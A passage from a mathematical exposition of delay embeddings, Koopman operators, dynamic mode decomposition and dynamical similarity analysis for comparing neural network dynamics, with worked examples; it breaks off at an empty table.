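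Das and Giannakis (2017), in *Delay-coordinate maps and the spectra of Koopman operators*, prove a related result for a broad class of systems, including partly chaotic ones. They compute functions of the state from the distances between delay vectors. As the number of delays goes to infinity, these functions approach combinations of functions that each oscillate at a single frequency and so evolve linearly.

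### The Hankel matrix

To use delay vectors in a computation, the analyst places them side by side as the columns of a Hankel matrix. Suppose that two neurons, $a$ and $b$, give five measurements each. With three delays and a spacing of one step, the matrix is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2 & a_3 \\ b_1 & b_2 & b_3 \\ a_2 & a_3 & a_4 \\ b_2 & b_3 & b_4 \\ a_3 & a_4 & a_5 \\ b_3 & b_4 & b_5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

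The oldest values in each column of $H$ are at the top. Some researchers put the newest first, which only reorders the rows. Each column is the previous one advanced by one time step, so regressing each column on the one before it estimates the update rule of the delay vectors. Shuffling the original recording changes which values share a column, so $H$ depends on temporal order, unlike the scores of the geometric measures.

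For $n$ channels, $p$ delays and $m$ time steps, $H$ has $np$ rows and $m-p+1$ columns. If the delays are $\tau$ steps apart, it has $m-(p-1)\tau$ columns. A recording of 100 neurons over 1,000 steps, with 20 delays, gives a matrix of 2,000 rows and 981 columns. For several trials, the analyst builds a matrix for each and joins them side by side, so that no column mixes the end of one trial with the start of the next.

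In recordings with many channels, Deyle and Sugihara's result allows the $2d+1$ total values in Takens' theorem to come from any mixture of channels and delays. For an attractor of dimension 3, seven values are enough, and 100 neurons usually supply them in a single time step. Delays may then be unnecessary for recovering the state, but they may still be useful for making the dynamics linear.

In *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition*, Brunton, Johnson and colleagues (2014) stacked delayed copies of the measurements for this second purpose. They analysed recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain. A linear rule fitted to $n$ channels has at most $n$ eigenvalues. With tens of channels and hundreds of samples per second, this was often too few to describe the activity in a one-second window. Stacking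 $p$ copies raised the limit to $np$, and they used the smallest $p$ that made $np$ more than twice the number of samples.

Neighbouring rows of $H$ are often nearly identical, so analysts commonly compute the singular value decomposition of $H$ and keep only its leading components. Kamb and colleagues explain that the resulting coordinates are uncorrelated and equally scaled, so the reconstructed attractor is not stretched along one axis. Equal scaling also magnifies noise in weak components, which is one reason to discard them.

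### How many delays, and how far apart

Singhal and colleagues note that, with noiseless data and enough delays, any spacing works in theory. In practice, the spacing matters a great deal. In the cosine example, if the state turns by only 1 degree per step, two successive values are almost equal, and the ellipse they trace is about 115 times as long as it is wide. Noise of about 1% of the signal's amplitude is enough to blur the ellipse's two sides together. This problem is called redundancy, because the second coordinate adds almost no information to the first.

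The analyst can widen the ellipse by spacing the values further apart or by using more of them. Plotting two values taken 90 steps apart gives a perfect circle, and so does plotting 360 successive values, although that circle lies in a space of 360 dimensions. The shape depends largely on the total length of the window, and Eftekhari and colleagues cite a recommendation to make it about as long as the system's average cycle. A longer spacing is not always better, because at 180 steps the second value is always minus the first and the ellipse collapses to a line.

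Chaotic systems also limit how far back the delays can usefully reach, because small differences grow. If an error doubles at every step, a measurement accurate to 0.001 determines the value ten steps later only to within about 1. Measurements from further back are nearly unrelated to the current value, a problem known as irrelevancy. Including them folds the reconstructed attractor into a more complicated shape than the original, and states that were neighbours may end up far apart.

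Eftekhari and colleagues connect both problems to a theorem. They ask when the delay map approximately preserves distances, so that

$$\epsilon_l \le \frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(y)\|^2}{p\,\|x-y\|^2} \le \epsilon_u$$

for all pairs of different states, with $\epsilon_l$ close to $\epsilon_u$. Their answer depends on the "stable rank", which measures how many substantially different directions the delays contribute. It has to be large enough in proportion to the dimension of the attractor. With a good spacing it grows as the analyst adds delays, but if the spacing is too short or too long it soon levels off, and further delays do not improve the embedding.

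The quantities in this theorem are unknown for a real recording, so analysts use heuristics to choose the settings. One, "false nearest neighbours", adds delays until including another no longer separates points that looked close. Methods that fit a linear rule can instead choose the settings by how well the rule predicts.

### Fractal attractors and driven systems

The attractor of a chaotic system is usually a fractal rather than a smooth manifold, so the original theorem applies only to some larger manifold that contains it. For a network of 100 neurons, that manifold could require 201 delays. Gutman describes a generalization, published a decade after Takens' paper, that replaces the dimension of the manifold with the box-counting dimension of the attractor. This dimension measures how quickly the number of small boxes needed to cover the attractor grows as the boxes shrink, and it need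 not be an integer. If it is 2.1, five delays are enough, because 5 is more than twice 2.1. The generalization also holds the dynamics fixed and replaces "generic" with a probabilistic notion under which almost every smooth observable works, subject to conditions on states with short periods.

External input is a more serious difficulty for neuroscience. Suppose a network follows $x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + \cos(\omega t)$. After a few steps, its activity is a pure oscillation at the frequency of the input. Two delays then evolve with eigenvalues $e^{\pm i\omega}$, as in the cosine example, and the network's own decay rate of 0.5 does not appear. The reconstruction is accurate, but it describes the network and the source of its input as one system.

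*Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. I. Deterministic Forcing* (Stark, 1999) proves separate versions of Takens' theorem for unknown and known input. When the input is unknown, the delays must also capture the state of its source, so the number of delays required rises with the source's dimension. When the input is known, the analyst can supply it directly, and $2d+1$ delays are again enough, where $d$ is the dimension of the driven system alone. In the example, subtracting the known input from $x(t+1)$ leaves $0.5x(t)$, which reveals the decay rate. *Delay Embeddings for Forced Systems. II. Stochastic Forcing* (Stark, Broomhead and Davies, 2003) extends the theory to random input.

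Singhal and colleagues used the version for known input to infer the connections in simulated networks of 100 electrochemical oscillators. For each oscillator, they treated the signals from all the others as known input. This is an approximation because it ignores that oscillator's effect on the others. The method needed 7,500 samples to reach the same accuracy as embedding the whole network at once with 17,500 samples.

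## Fitting a linear operator to nonlinear dynamics

Delay vectors follow an update rule that is usually nonlinear and has no known formula. Comparing two such rules requires writing them in a common form, and DSA and several related methods use a matrix fitted by regression. A matrix can approximate a nonlinear network's dynamics because every deterministic system has an exact linear description in terms of functions of its state. That description usually has infinitely many dimensions, whereas the regression uses finitely many.

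### The Koopman operator

Let $f$ be the update rule of an autonomous system. The Koopman operator $K$ turns any observable $\psi$, such as one neuron's activity or its square, into another observable:

$$(K\psi)(x) = \psi(f(x)).$$

The value of $K\psi$ at the current state is the value $\psi$ will have one step later. For example, if the rule is $x \to 0.5x$ and $\psi(x) = x^2$, then $(K\psi)(x) = 0.25x^2$. Bernard Koopman introduced this view of dynamics in the 1930s (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026, *Koopman operator theory*).

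The operator is linear because, for any numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$K(a\psi_1 + b\psi_2)(x) = a\,\psi_1(f(x)) + b\,\psi_2(f(x)) = a\,(K\psi_1)(x) + b\,(K\psi_2)(x).$$

This uses only the definition of adding two functions, so it holds however nonlinear $f$ is. $K$ also keeps all the information in $f$, since applying $K$ to the coordinates of the state gives back $f$. The drawback is that $K$ acts on functions of the state, which form an infinite-dimensional space even for a network of 100 neurons, whose state is only 100 numbers.

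### An example that closes

Consider a system with two variables:

$$x_1 \to 0.9x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5x_2 + x_1^2.$$

The square makes it nonlinear. Now follow the three observables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$. After one step $x_1^2$ becomes $(0.9x_1)^2 = 0.81x_1^2$, so no further observable is needed:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \\ x_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

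From the state (1, 0), the original rule leads to (0.9, 1) and then (0.81, 1.31). The matrix takes (1, 0, 1) to (0.9, 1, 0.81) and then to (0.81, 1.31, 0.656), and the first two entries match the original rule at every step. The ordinary linearization around the fixed point at zero drops the square, so it predicts that $x_2$ stays at 0.

*Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Brunton, Brunton and colleagues, 2015) analyses a continuous-time version of this system. The three observables span a Koopman-invariant subspace, meaning that $K$ turns any weighted sum of the three into another weighted sum of the same three. We call such a set closed.

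An eigenfunction is an observable that $K$ merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue, so that $\varphi(f(x)) = \lambda\varphi(x)$. The matrix has its eigenvalues on the diagonal, and the eigenfunctions are

$$\varphi_1 = x_1 \;\;(0.9), \qquad \varphi_2 = x_2 - \frac{x_1^2}{0.31} \;\;(0.5), \qquad \varphi_3 = x_1^2 \;\;(0.81).$$

For $\varphi_2$, one step gives $0.5x_2 + x_1^2 - 0.81x_1^2/0.31$, which equals $0.5\,(x_2 - x_1^2/0.31)$. This eigenfunction measures how far the state lies above or below the parabola $x_2 = 3.23x_1^2$, and that distance halves at every step.

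To get the state back, we write it as a sum of eigenfunctions, each multiplied by a fixed vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} = \varphi_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \varphi_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} + \varphi_3 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3.23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors are the Koopman modes. Multiplying each term by its eigenvalue to the power $t$ gives the prediction $t$ steps ahead. Mezić and colleagues point out that the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are properties of the operator, while the modes depend on which observables the analyst wants to reconstruct. Two electrode arrays in the same circuit would therefore have different modes.

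The eigenvalue 0.81 is the square of 0.9, because products of eigenfunctions are themselves eigenfunctions:

$$(\varphi_1\varphi_2)(f(x)) = \varphi_1(f(x))\,\varphi_2(f(x)) = \lambda_1\lambda_2\,\varphi_1(x)\,\varphi_2(x).$$

So $x_1^3$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.729, $\varphi_1\varphi_2$ is one with eigenvalue 0.45, and there are infinitely many more. The 3×3 matrix has only three of these eigenvalues. Two analysts who choose different observables for the same system can therefore find different eigenvalues without either making a mistake.

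### Dynamic mode decomposition

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates a matrix from data. Put the measurements at a set of moments in the columns of $X$, and the measurements one step later in the corresponding columns of $Y$. The estimate is

$$A = YX^{+},$$

where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. With the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, keeping only the nonzero singular values, it is $X^{+} = V\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$. This $A$ minimizes $\|AX - Y\|_F$, and if several matrices fit equally well, it is the one with the smallest entries overall.

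The columns of $X$ and $Y$ do not have to be in temporal order, because reordering them leaves $A$ unchanged as long as each measurement stays paired with its successor. An analyst can therefore pool many short trials.

*On Dynamic Mode Decomposition* proves that $AX = Y$ holds if and only if, whenever a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ is zero, the same weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ is also zero. This condition always holds when the columns of $X$ are linearly independent. With 200 neurons and 100 time steps, for example, DMD will usually fit the data perfectly, however nonlinear the network is. A perfect fit to the data used in the regression is therefore not evidence that the dynamics are linear in the measured variables.

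DMD on raw measurements also depends on which states the recording happens to visit. Suppose that an analyst measures only $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example above, for one step from each of many starting points. If the starting values of both variables are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, the fitted matrix approaches the one on the left below. If $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1 instead, the regression uses $x_1$ as a partial substitute for $x_1^2$, and the matrix approaches the one on the right:

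$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No rotation turns one of these matrices into the other, although both come from the same system. Adding $x_1^2$ as a third measurement makes both samples give the exact 3×3 matrix.

### Extended DMD and kernel DMD

Extended DMD applies this remedy systematically. In *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator*, Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley (2014) choose a dictionary of observables $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$, evaluate it at every measured state, and apply the same regression to the resulting values. Plain DMD is the special case in which the dictionary contains only the measured variables. If the fitted matrix is $A$ and a row vector $w$ satisfies $wA = \lambda w$, then the weighted sum $w_1\psi_1 + \dots + w_N\psi_N$ approximates an eigenfunction. In the example, the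 row vector for $\lambda = 0.5$ is (0, 1, −3.23), which gives $\varphi_2$.

A larger dictionary can make the model worse. Mezić and colleagues use a system whose first variable follows $x_1 \to 0.9x_1$ and whose second follows

$$x_2 \to 0.4\,(\sin x_2 + x_1^2) + 0.01x_2^2.$$

The dictionary $\{1, x_1, x_1^2\}$ is closed, so it has no error, although it omits $x_2$. Adding $x_2$ raises the worst relative one-step prediction error over all weighted sums of the dictionary to 4.8%. Adding $x_2^2$ as well raises it to 82.3%, because the next value of $x_2^2$ contains terms such as $x_1^4$ and $x_1^2 \sin x_2$, which no weighted sum of the dictionary can match.

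The size of the dictionary is also a practical problem. There are about $10^{30}$ polynomials of degree up to 20 in 256 variables, as Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis (2014) note in *A Kernel-Based Method for Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis*. Their method, kernel DMD, never evaluates them individually. It uses the fact that the nonzero eigenvalues depend only on inner products between dictionary vectors, which a simple formula can supply. For two variables, the kernel

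$$k(x,z) = (1 + x_1z_1 + x_2z_2)^2$$

equals the inner product of the vectors $(1, \sqrt2x_1, \sqrt2x_2, \sqrt2x_1x_2, x_1^2, x_2^2)$ evaluated at $x$ and $z$. Raising the power to 20 covers all polynomials up to degree 20 at almost no extra cost.

For $M$ pairs of states $(x_i, y_i)$, the method computes two $M \times M$ matrices, $\hat G_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$ and $\hat A_{ij} = k(y_i,x_j)$. It decomposes the first as $\hat G = Q\Sigma^2Q^\top$ and computes the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{+}Q^\top \hat A\, Q\Sigma^{+}$. The size of the calculation depends on the number of samples instead of the number of dictionary functions. Choosing a kernel still means choosing a dictionary, and Williams, Rowley and Kevrekidis leave open which choice is best.

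### DMD on the Hankel matrix

Delay vectors are a dictionary generated by the system's own dynamics. If the measurement is $\psi$, then the values at successive steps are $\psi$, $K\psi$, $K^2\psi$ and so on, all evaluated at the same starting state. The regression only has to predict the newest value in the next delay vector, because the other entries are copied from the current one.

In the three-observable example, suppose that we record $x_2$ alone. It is a sum of a term that shrinks by 0.5 and a term that shrinks by 0.81, so two delays are enough:

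$$x_2(t+1) = 1.31\,x_2(t) - 0.405\,x_2(t-1).$$

The coefficients are the sum of the two eigenvalues and minus their product. When the system starts at (1, 0), the first three values of $x_2$ are 0, 1 and 1.31, and the formula correctly gives the third from the first two. Hankel DMD recovers the eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.81 without the analyst having to guess that $x_1^2$ matters. It does not recover 0.9, however many delays are added, because $x_2$ depends on $x_1$ only through its square and so has the same history for $x_1$ and $-x_1$.

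The variant in *Beyond Geometry* follows an earlier method called HAVOK, the Hankel alternative view of Koopman. For each recording it has four steps:

1. Build the Hankel matrix $H$, whose columns are the delay vectors $z(t)$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $H = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are patterns across channels and delays, in order of their strength in the recording. The rows of $V^\top$ are the time courses of these patterns, all rescaled to the same overall size.
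3. Keep the $r$ strongest patterns, where $r$ is the rank. Each moment is now described by $r$ numbers, $v(t) = \Sigma_r^{-1}U_r^\top z(t)$.
4. Find the $r \times r$ matrix $A$ that minimizes the sum of $\|v(t+1) - Av(t)\|^2$ over the recording.

The networks being compared can have different numbers of neurons, but their matrices must have the same rank. For networks trained on the three-bit memory task, the researchers kept 10 principal components of the activity and used 75 delays. This gave delay vectors with 750 entries, which they reduced to rank 100. In *DSA*, the accompanying software by Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov, the user chooses the delays and the rank.

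Rescaling the time courses in step 2 is called whitening. *Interface Fluctuations in a Turbulent Binary Fluid using Data-Driven Methods* (2026) also truncates the decomposition of the Hankel matrix but projects onto the leading patterns without equalizing their scales. If both procedures keep the same patterns, their matrices are related by $\Sigma_r^{-1}A\Sigma_r$, so they have the same eigenvalues but different entries.

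A method that aligns matrices by rotation depends on their entries. Whitening over whole cycles turns the ellipse of the cosine example back into a circle, and the fitted matrix becomes a rotation by $\omega$. Whitening therefore removes a difference that came only from the reconstruction. Truncation, like CKA, favours strong patterns, so it can discard a weak pattern that has a large effect on what happens next.

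### Where a finite linear model breaks down

Few nonlinear systems have a finite closed set of observables that includes the state. Adding a quadratic term to a linear rule can be enough to prevent one, as in $x \to 0.5x + x^2$. Applying $K$ to $x$ once gives a polynomial of degree 2, and each further application doubles the degree. No polynomial in this sequence is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so no finite closed set can contain $x$. Near zero, there is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5, which begins $x + 4x^2 + \dots$. It is a closed set by itself, but writing $x$ in terms of it takes an infinite series. Brunton and colleagues note that eigenfunctions always give an exact linear model, but that finding them and recovering the state from them can both be hard.

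Several isolated attractors are also hard to capture. Brunton and colleagues argue that no finite linear model that includes the state can represent several isolated fixed points, because a linear system cannot have several. The argument has a gap, because a matrix that leaves two vectors unchanged also leaves every vector on the line between them unchanged, but the vectors in between need not correspond to real states. For example, (1, 0, 5) is not a real state in the three-observable model, because 5 is not the square of 1.

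A different argument covers many memory networks. Suppose the state space is connected, every trajectory settles at one of finitely many fixed points, and a finite set of continuous observables is closed. Applying the matrix repeatedly then carries the observables of any starting state to their values at the fixed point where its trajectory ends. This limit is a linear map, so its result varies continuously with the starting state and cannot jump at the border between two basins of attraction. The observables must therefore have the same values at all the fixed points, so they cannot be used to distinguish one memory from another.

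Discontinuous observables avoid this restriction. A function that equals 1 in one basin and 0 everywhere else is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1. Smooth dictionaries can only approximate the jump, and for a network that stores three bits they must separate eight basins. Mezić and colleagues used three dictionaries and 25 one-step samples to fit extended DMD to the Duffing oscillator, which has two stable resting states. All three models roughly located both states. But they recomputed the observables from the predicted state after every four steps, so the predictions did not come from a purely linear model.

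Chaotic systems cause a deeper problem because they may have no useful eigenfunctions. Let the state be an angle $\theta$ that doubles at each step. The operator turns $\cos\theta$ into $\cos2\theta$, then $\cos4\theta$, and never returns to a function it has already produced. The only square-integrable eigenfunctions are constants. DMD still returns eigenvalues, because every square matrix has them. If the dictionary is $\cos\theta, \cos2\theta, \dots, \cos10\theta$ and the samples cover the circle evenly, all ten eigenvalues are zero in the limit of many samples. The fitted model then predicts that the signal vanishes within four steps, although the actual signal does not decay.

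In other chaotic systems the operator has a continuous spectrum, which is a band of frequencies instead of the separate frequencies of a simpler system. A finite matrix replaces the band with a few points whose positions depend on the dictionary and the rank. *Data-driven spectral analysis of the Koopman operator* (2017) presents a way to separate the discrete and continuous parts using one long trajectory. The method requires that the system's statistics do not change over time and that the trajectory samples all of the system's typical behaviour.

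A small fitting error does not guarantee that the model has found the right structure. *ResKoopNet* (2025) reports that, in a test on turbulence, Hankel DMD produced modes with small residuals that still did not show the main structure of the pressure field.

### What is known about convergence

The main guarantees are for extended DMD. *On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (Korda and Mezić, 2017) treats two limits separately.

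In one, the dictionary is fixed and the number of samples grows. With probability one, the fitted matrix then converges to the best approximation of $K$ that the dictionary allows, and its eigenvalues converge to those of that approximation. The samples must be independent draws from a probability distribution or come from a single ergodic trajectory, which visits each region in proportion to the region's probability. The set of states where a weighted sum of the dictionary functions equals zero must also have probability zero, unless all the weights are zero. A long recording of a network that has settled at a fixed point fails this condition, since almost all of its samples are the same state. The theorem can still apply if the analyst restarts the network from many initial states.

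In the other limit, the dictionary grows. If $K$ is bounded and its functions come from a complete orthonormal basis, the mean squared prediction error goes to zero for any given observable over any fixed number of steps. The dictionary does not have to be closed at any stage.

The convergence guarantees for the eigenvalues are weaker. Korda and Mezić prove that some subsequence of the fitted eigenvalues converges, and that the corresponding eigenfunctions converge in a weak sense that allows them to oscillate ever faster and average out to zero. The limiting eigenvalue is a true eigenvalue of $K$ unless the eigenfunctions average out to zero, in which case it may be spurious. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the fit will find every true eigenvalue. These limitations don't apply to a closed dictionary, for which the fitted eigenvalues are exactly those of $K$ on that set.

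Korda and Mezić also illustrate the difference with the chaotic rule $x \to 2x^2 - 1$, using polynomials up to degree eight as the dictionary. With 100 samples, the fitted matrix predicted about as accurately as the exact matrix for that dictionary, but estimating the eigenvalues accurately took far more samples. DSA's score depends on the fitted matrix, and *Beyond Geometry* suggests choosing the rank and the number of delays by how well the model predicts. A model chosen this way can predict well and still have inaccurate eigenvalues.

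The clearest case for DMD on delay vectors is a measurement whose successive values $\psi, K\psi, K^2\psi, \dots$ span a finite-dimensional space, as those of $x_2$ do in the example. Korda and Mezić observe that earlier convergence results by Arbabi and Mezić implicitly rely on such an assumption. *Beyond Geometry* cites Arbabi and Mezić's work for its delay method. All of these results also assume an autonomous system, so the regression for a driven network must include the network's input.

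### How conjugacy relates two Koopman operators

Suppose that $h$ is a conjugacy from $f$ to $g$, so that $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$. Let $K_f$ and $K_g$ be the two Koopman operators. Any observable $\psi$ of the second system gives an observable of the first: relabel the state with $h$ and then measure $\psi$. Write this as $T_h\psi = \psi \circ h$. Then

$$(K_f T_h \psi)(x) = \psi(h(f(x))) = \psi(g(h(x))) = (T_h K_g \psi)(x).$$

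This holds for every state and every observable, so

$$K_f T_h = T_h K_g.$$

The operator $T_h$ intertwines $K_f$ and $K_g$, meaning that $K_fT_h = T_hK_g$. Because $h$ is invertible, $T_h$ is too, so $K_g = T_h^{-1}K_fT_h$. This has the same form as $B = CAC^{-1}$, the condition for two linear systems to be conjugate. A nonlinear relabelling of states thus corresponds to a linear change of basis for observables, which lets researchers apply methods for comparing matrices to nonlinear networks.

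If $\varphi$ is an eigenfunction of $K_g$, then $\varphi \circ h$ is an eigenfunction of $K_f$ with the same eigenvalue. *Beyond Geometry* relies on this result and credits it to *Applied Koopmanism* (2012). The eigenvalues also depend on which observables are allowed, which is why the contractions $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 0.8x$ in the earlier example are topologically conjugate but have different fitted eigenvalues. The map that relates them, $h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)|x|^{0.322}$, is itself an eigenfunction of the first system, with eigenvalue 0.8. If all continuous observables are allowed, both systems have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue. If observables must be smooth at zero, the first system has only the powers of 0.5 and the second only the powers of 0.8. Topological conjugacy thus preserves the eigenvalues for continuous observables, and smooth conjugacy also preserves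 those for smooth ones. In practice, fitting a few smooth functions tests for something closer to smooth conjugacy.

Two systems can have the same eigenvalues without being conjugate. For example, the maps that double and triple an angle both give operators whose only square-integrable eigenfunctions are constants, so 1 is the only eigenvalue of each. But doubling has one fixed point (0 degrees) and tripling has two (0 and 180 degrees), so the maps cannot be conjugate.

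Unlike most changes of basis, the operator $T_h$ also preserves products, since $(\psi_1\psi_2)\circ h = (\psi_1\circ h)(\psi_2\circ h)$. If it sends $x_1$ to some function, it must send $x_1^2$ to the square of that function. An arbitrary invertible matrix can mix $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ in ways that no relabelling of states could produce, so two fitted matrices may align well even when no map between the state spaces induces the alignment.

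The fitted matrices are related by an exact change of basis only if both dictionaries are closed and $T_h$ maps the span of one onto the span of the other. An analyst who knew $h$ could arrange this mapping by measuring $\psi$ in one network and $\psi \circ h$ in the other. In real recordings, $h$ is unknown, the measured neurons are unrelated, and truncation keeps whichever patterns are strongest in each recording, so the matrices from two conjugate networks may not align perfectly.

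## Dynamical similarity analysis and the alignment of fitted operators

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares two networks through the matrices fitted to their recordings. It searches for the rotation or reflection that brings one matrix closest to the other, and its score is the distance that remains.

### From two recordings to one number

*Beyond Geometry* sets out the method in four steps:

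1. Record time series from both systems.
2. Embed each recording in a space with more dimensions.
3. Fit a matrix to each embedded recording that predicts the next state from the current one.
4. Align the two matrices and measure the distance between them.

In the standard version, steps 2 and 3 are the Hankel procedure described above, which reduces each network to an $r \times r$ matrix in whitened coordinates. Step 4 uses only these matrices. Unlike the geometric measures, DSA does not need the columns of the two recordings to correspond, so the recordings can differ in length, number of trials and number of neurons. They should still cover comparable parts of the state space, because the fitted matrix depends on which states a recording includes.

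*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) uses this procedure to compare models trained on twelve cognitive tasks. For each task and training run, the researchers projected the hidden states onto their leading principal components, fitted a matrix and computed the distance between every pair of matrices. They then averaged the distances over tasks and pairs of runs. Each trial had only six time steps, which limits the number of delays. With three delays, a trial provides four delay vectors and only three transitions between them.

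### Why the alignment acts on both sides

Suppose that a system follows $x(t+1) = Ax(t)$, and that we describe the same states in new coordinates, $y = Cx$. Then

$$y(t+1) = Cx(t+1) = CAx(t) = CAC^{-1}y(t).$$

When the states change from $x$ to $Cx$, the matrix changes from $A$ to $CAC^{-1}$. The factors apply from right to left, so $C^{-1}$ first converts the new coordinates to the old ones, $A$ then advances the state by one step, and $C$ converts the result back. For a rotation or reflection, $C^{-1}$ is $C^\top$.

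Using $CA$ instead, which treats the matrix as a table of states, can make systems with different dynamics appear identical. For example, let $A_1$ be a rotation by 45 degrees per step and let $A_2$ be the identity matrix, under which the state never moves. If $C = A_1$, then $CA_2 = A_1$, so the one-sided distance is zero even though the first system oscillates. With the two-sided form, $CA_2C^\top$ is the identity for every orthogonal $C$, so the distance is 1.08.

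*Beyond Geometry* calls the two-sided comparison Procrustes analysis over vector fields. The vector field here represents the dynamics as arrows, each leading from one state to the next. Rotating the field turns every arrow and moves its starting point, whereas $CA$ turns the arrows but leaves their starting points in place. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the two-sided transformation as the vector-field counterpart of the alignment step in Procrustes distance.

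### Two forms of the distance

The Euclidean form of the DSA distance is

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C \in O(r)} \|A_1 - CA_2C^\top\|_F,$$

where $O(r)$ is the set of orthogonal $r \times r$ matrices. The angular form treats each matrix as a long vector of entries and measures the angle between the two vectors:

$$\theta(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C \in O(r)} \arccos \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A_1^\top CA_2C^\top)}{\|A_1\|_F \, \|A_2\|_F}.$$

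The trace in the numerator sums the products of corresponding entries. The angle ranges from 0 to $\pi$ radians. The same $C$ is best for both forms because orthogonal alignment does not change the norm of a matrix.

The angular form does not change when a whole matrix is multiplied by a positive factor. If we fit one number to each of the contractions $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 0.8x$, the Euclidean distance is 0.3 and the angle is zero. The difference reappears if the fit includes more observables. With $x$ and $x^2$, the matrices have diagonals (0.5, 0.25) and (0.8, 0.64), which are not proportional, and the angle is 0.21.

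In some versions of the software, the choice of form matters less than the option names suggest. *Tutorial 5*, a course notebook by Ostrow and Murphy that contains a full implementation, scales both matrices to a norm of 1 before aligning them. Its "euclidean" option therefore also discards overall scale, and the distance it returns always equals $2\sin(\theta/2)$.

### Why orthogonal matrices give a metric

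Williams and colleagues showed that Procrustes distance is a metric because orthogonal matrices form a group and are isometries. Being a group means that products and inverses of allowed alignments are also allowed, and being isometries means that they leave distances unchanged. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) states the result for any group of isometries on any metric space. This covers DSA, because applying $A \to CAC^\top$ to two matrices leaves the distance between them unchanged.

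The triangle inequality shows how the two properties work together. Let $P$ be the best alignment of $A_2$ to $A_1$, and $Q$ the best alignment of $A_3$ to $A_2$. Their product $PQ$ is orthogonal, so it is a candidate for aligning $A_3$ to $A_1$, though perhaps not the best one. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned} d(A_1,A_3) &\le \|A_1 - PQA_3Q^\top P^\top\|_F \\ &\le \|A_1 - PA_2P^\top\|_F + \|P(A_2 - QA_3Q^\top)P^\top\|_F \\ &= d(A_1,A_2) + d(A_2,A_3). \end{aligned}$$

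The last line drops the outer $P$ and $P^\top$, which don't change the norm. A distance of zero means the two fitted matrices are orthogonally conjugate. DSA is therefore a metric on classes of orthogonally conjugate matrices, not on the matrices themselves.

*Beyond Geometry* notes that an analyst who only wants to identify conjugacy can give up the metric properties and let $C$ be any invertible matrix. The following pair illustrates the cost:

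$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $C$ multiplies the second coordinate by $s$, it turns the 1 in $J$ into $1/s$, so a large enough $s$ brings $J$ as close to $D$ as we like. Transforming $D$ instead has no effect, because $CDC^{-1} = D$ for every invertible $C$, and the distance stays at 1. The score therefore depends on which matrix we transform. It can also approach zero for systems that, like $D$ and $J$, are not linearly conjugate. The software's package page, PyPI's *Generalized DSA*, recommends that users interested only in conjugacy compare eigenvalues instead.

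### Equal eigenvalues, unequal dynamics

Orthogonal conjugacy, as the earlier example of temporary growth showed, can separate systems whose eigenvalues agree. The DSA distance measures how far apart such systems are. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and an invertible change of basis makes them identical:

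$$CBC^{-1} = A \quad \text{for} \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This $C$ is a shear, which slides states sideways in proportion to their second coordinate. It is not orthogonal, so DSA cannot use it.

To find the DSA distance, split $B$ into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

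Orthogonal alignment keeps the symmetric part of a matrix symmetric and the antisymmetric part antisymmetric, so the two parts contribute separately to the squared distance. $A$ has no antisymmetric part, so the antisymmetric part of $B$ contributes its full squared norm, 0.5, for any $C$. For two symmetric matrices, as *On the Equivariance Properties of Self-adjoint Matrices* (2019) explains, the best alignment matches their eigenvectors in order of eigenvalue. The symmetric part of $B$ has eigenvalues 1.239 and 0.161, and $A$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Each pair differs by 0.339, which adds $2 \times 0.339^2 = 0.229$. The squared distance is therefore $0.5 + 0.229 = 0.729$, and the distance is 0.854. Without alignment the distance would be 1, so the best rotation, about 34 degrees, removes only a small part of the difference.

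The two systems do behave differently in the short run. Starting from the state (0, 1), these are the distances from the origin:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
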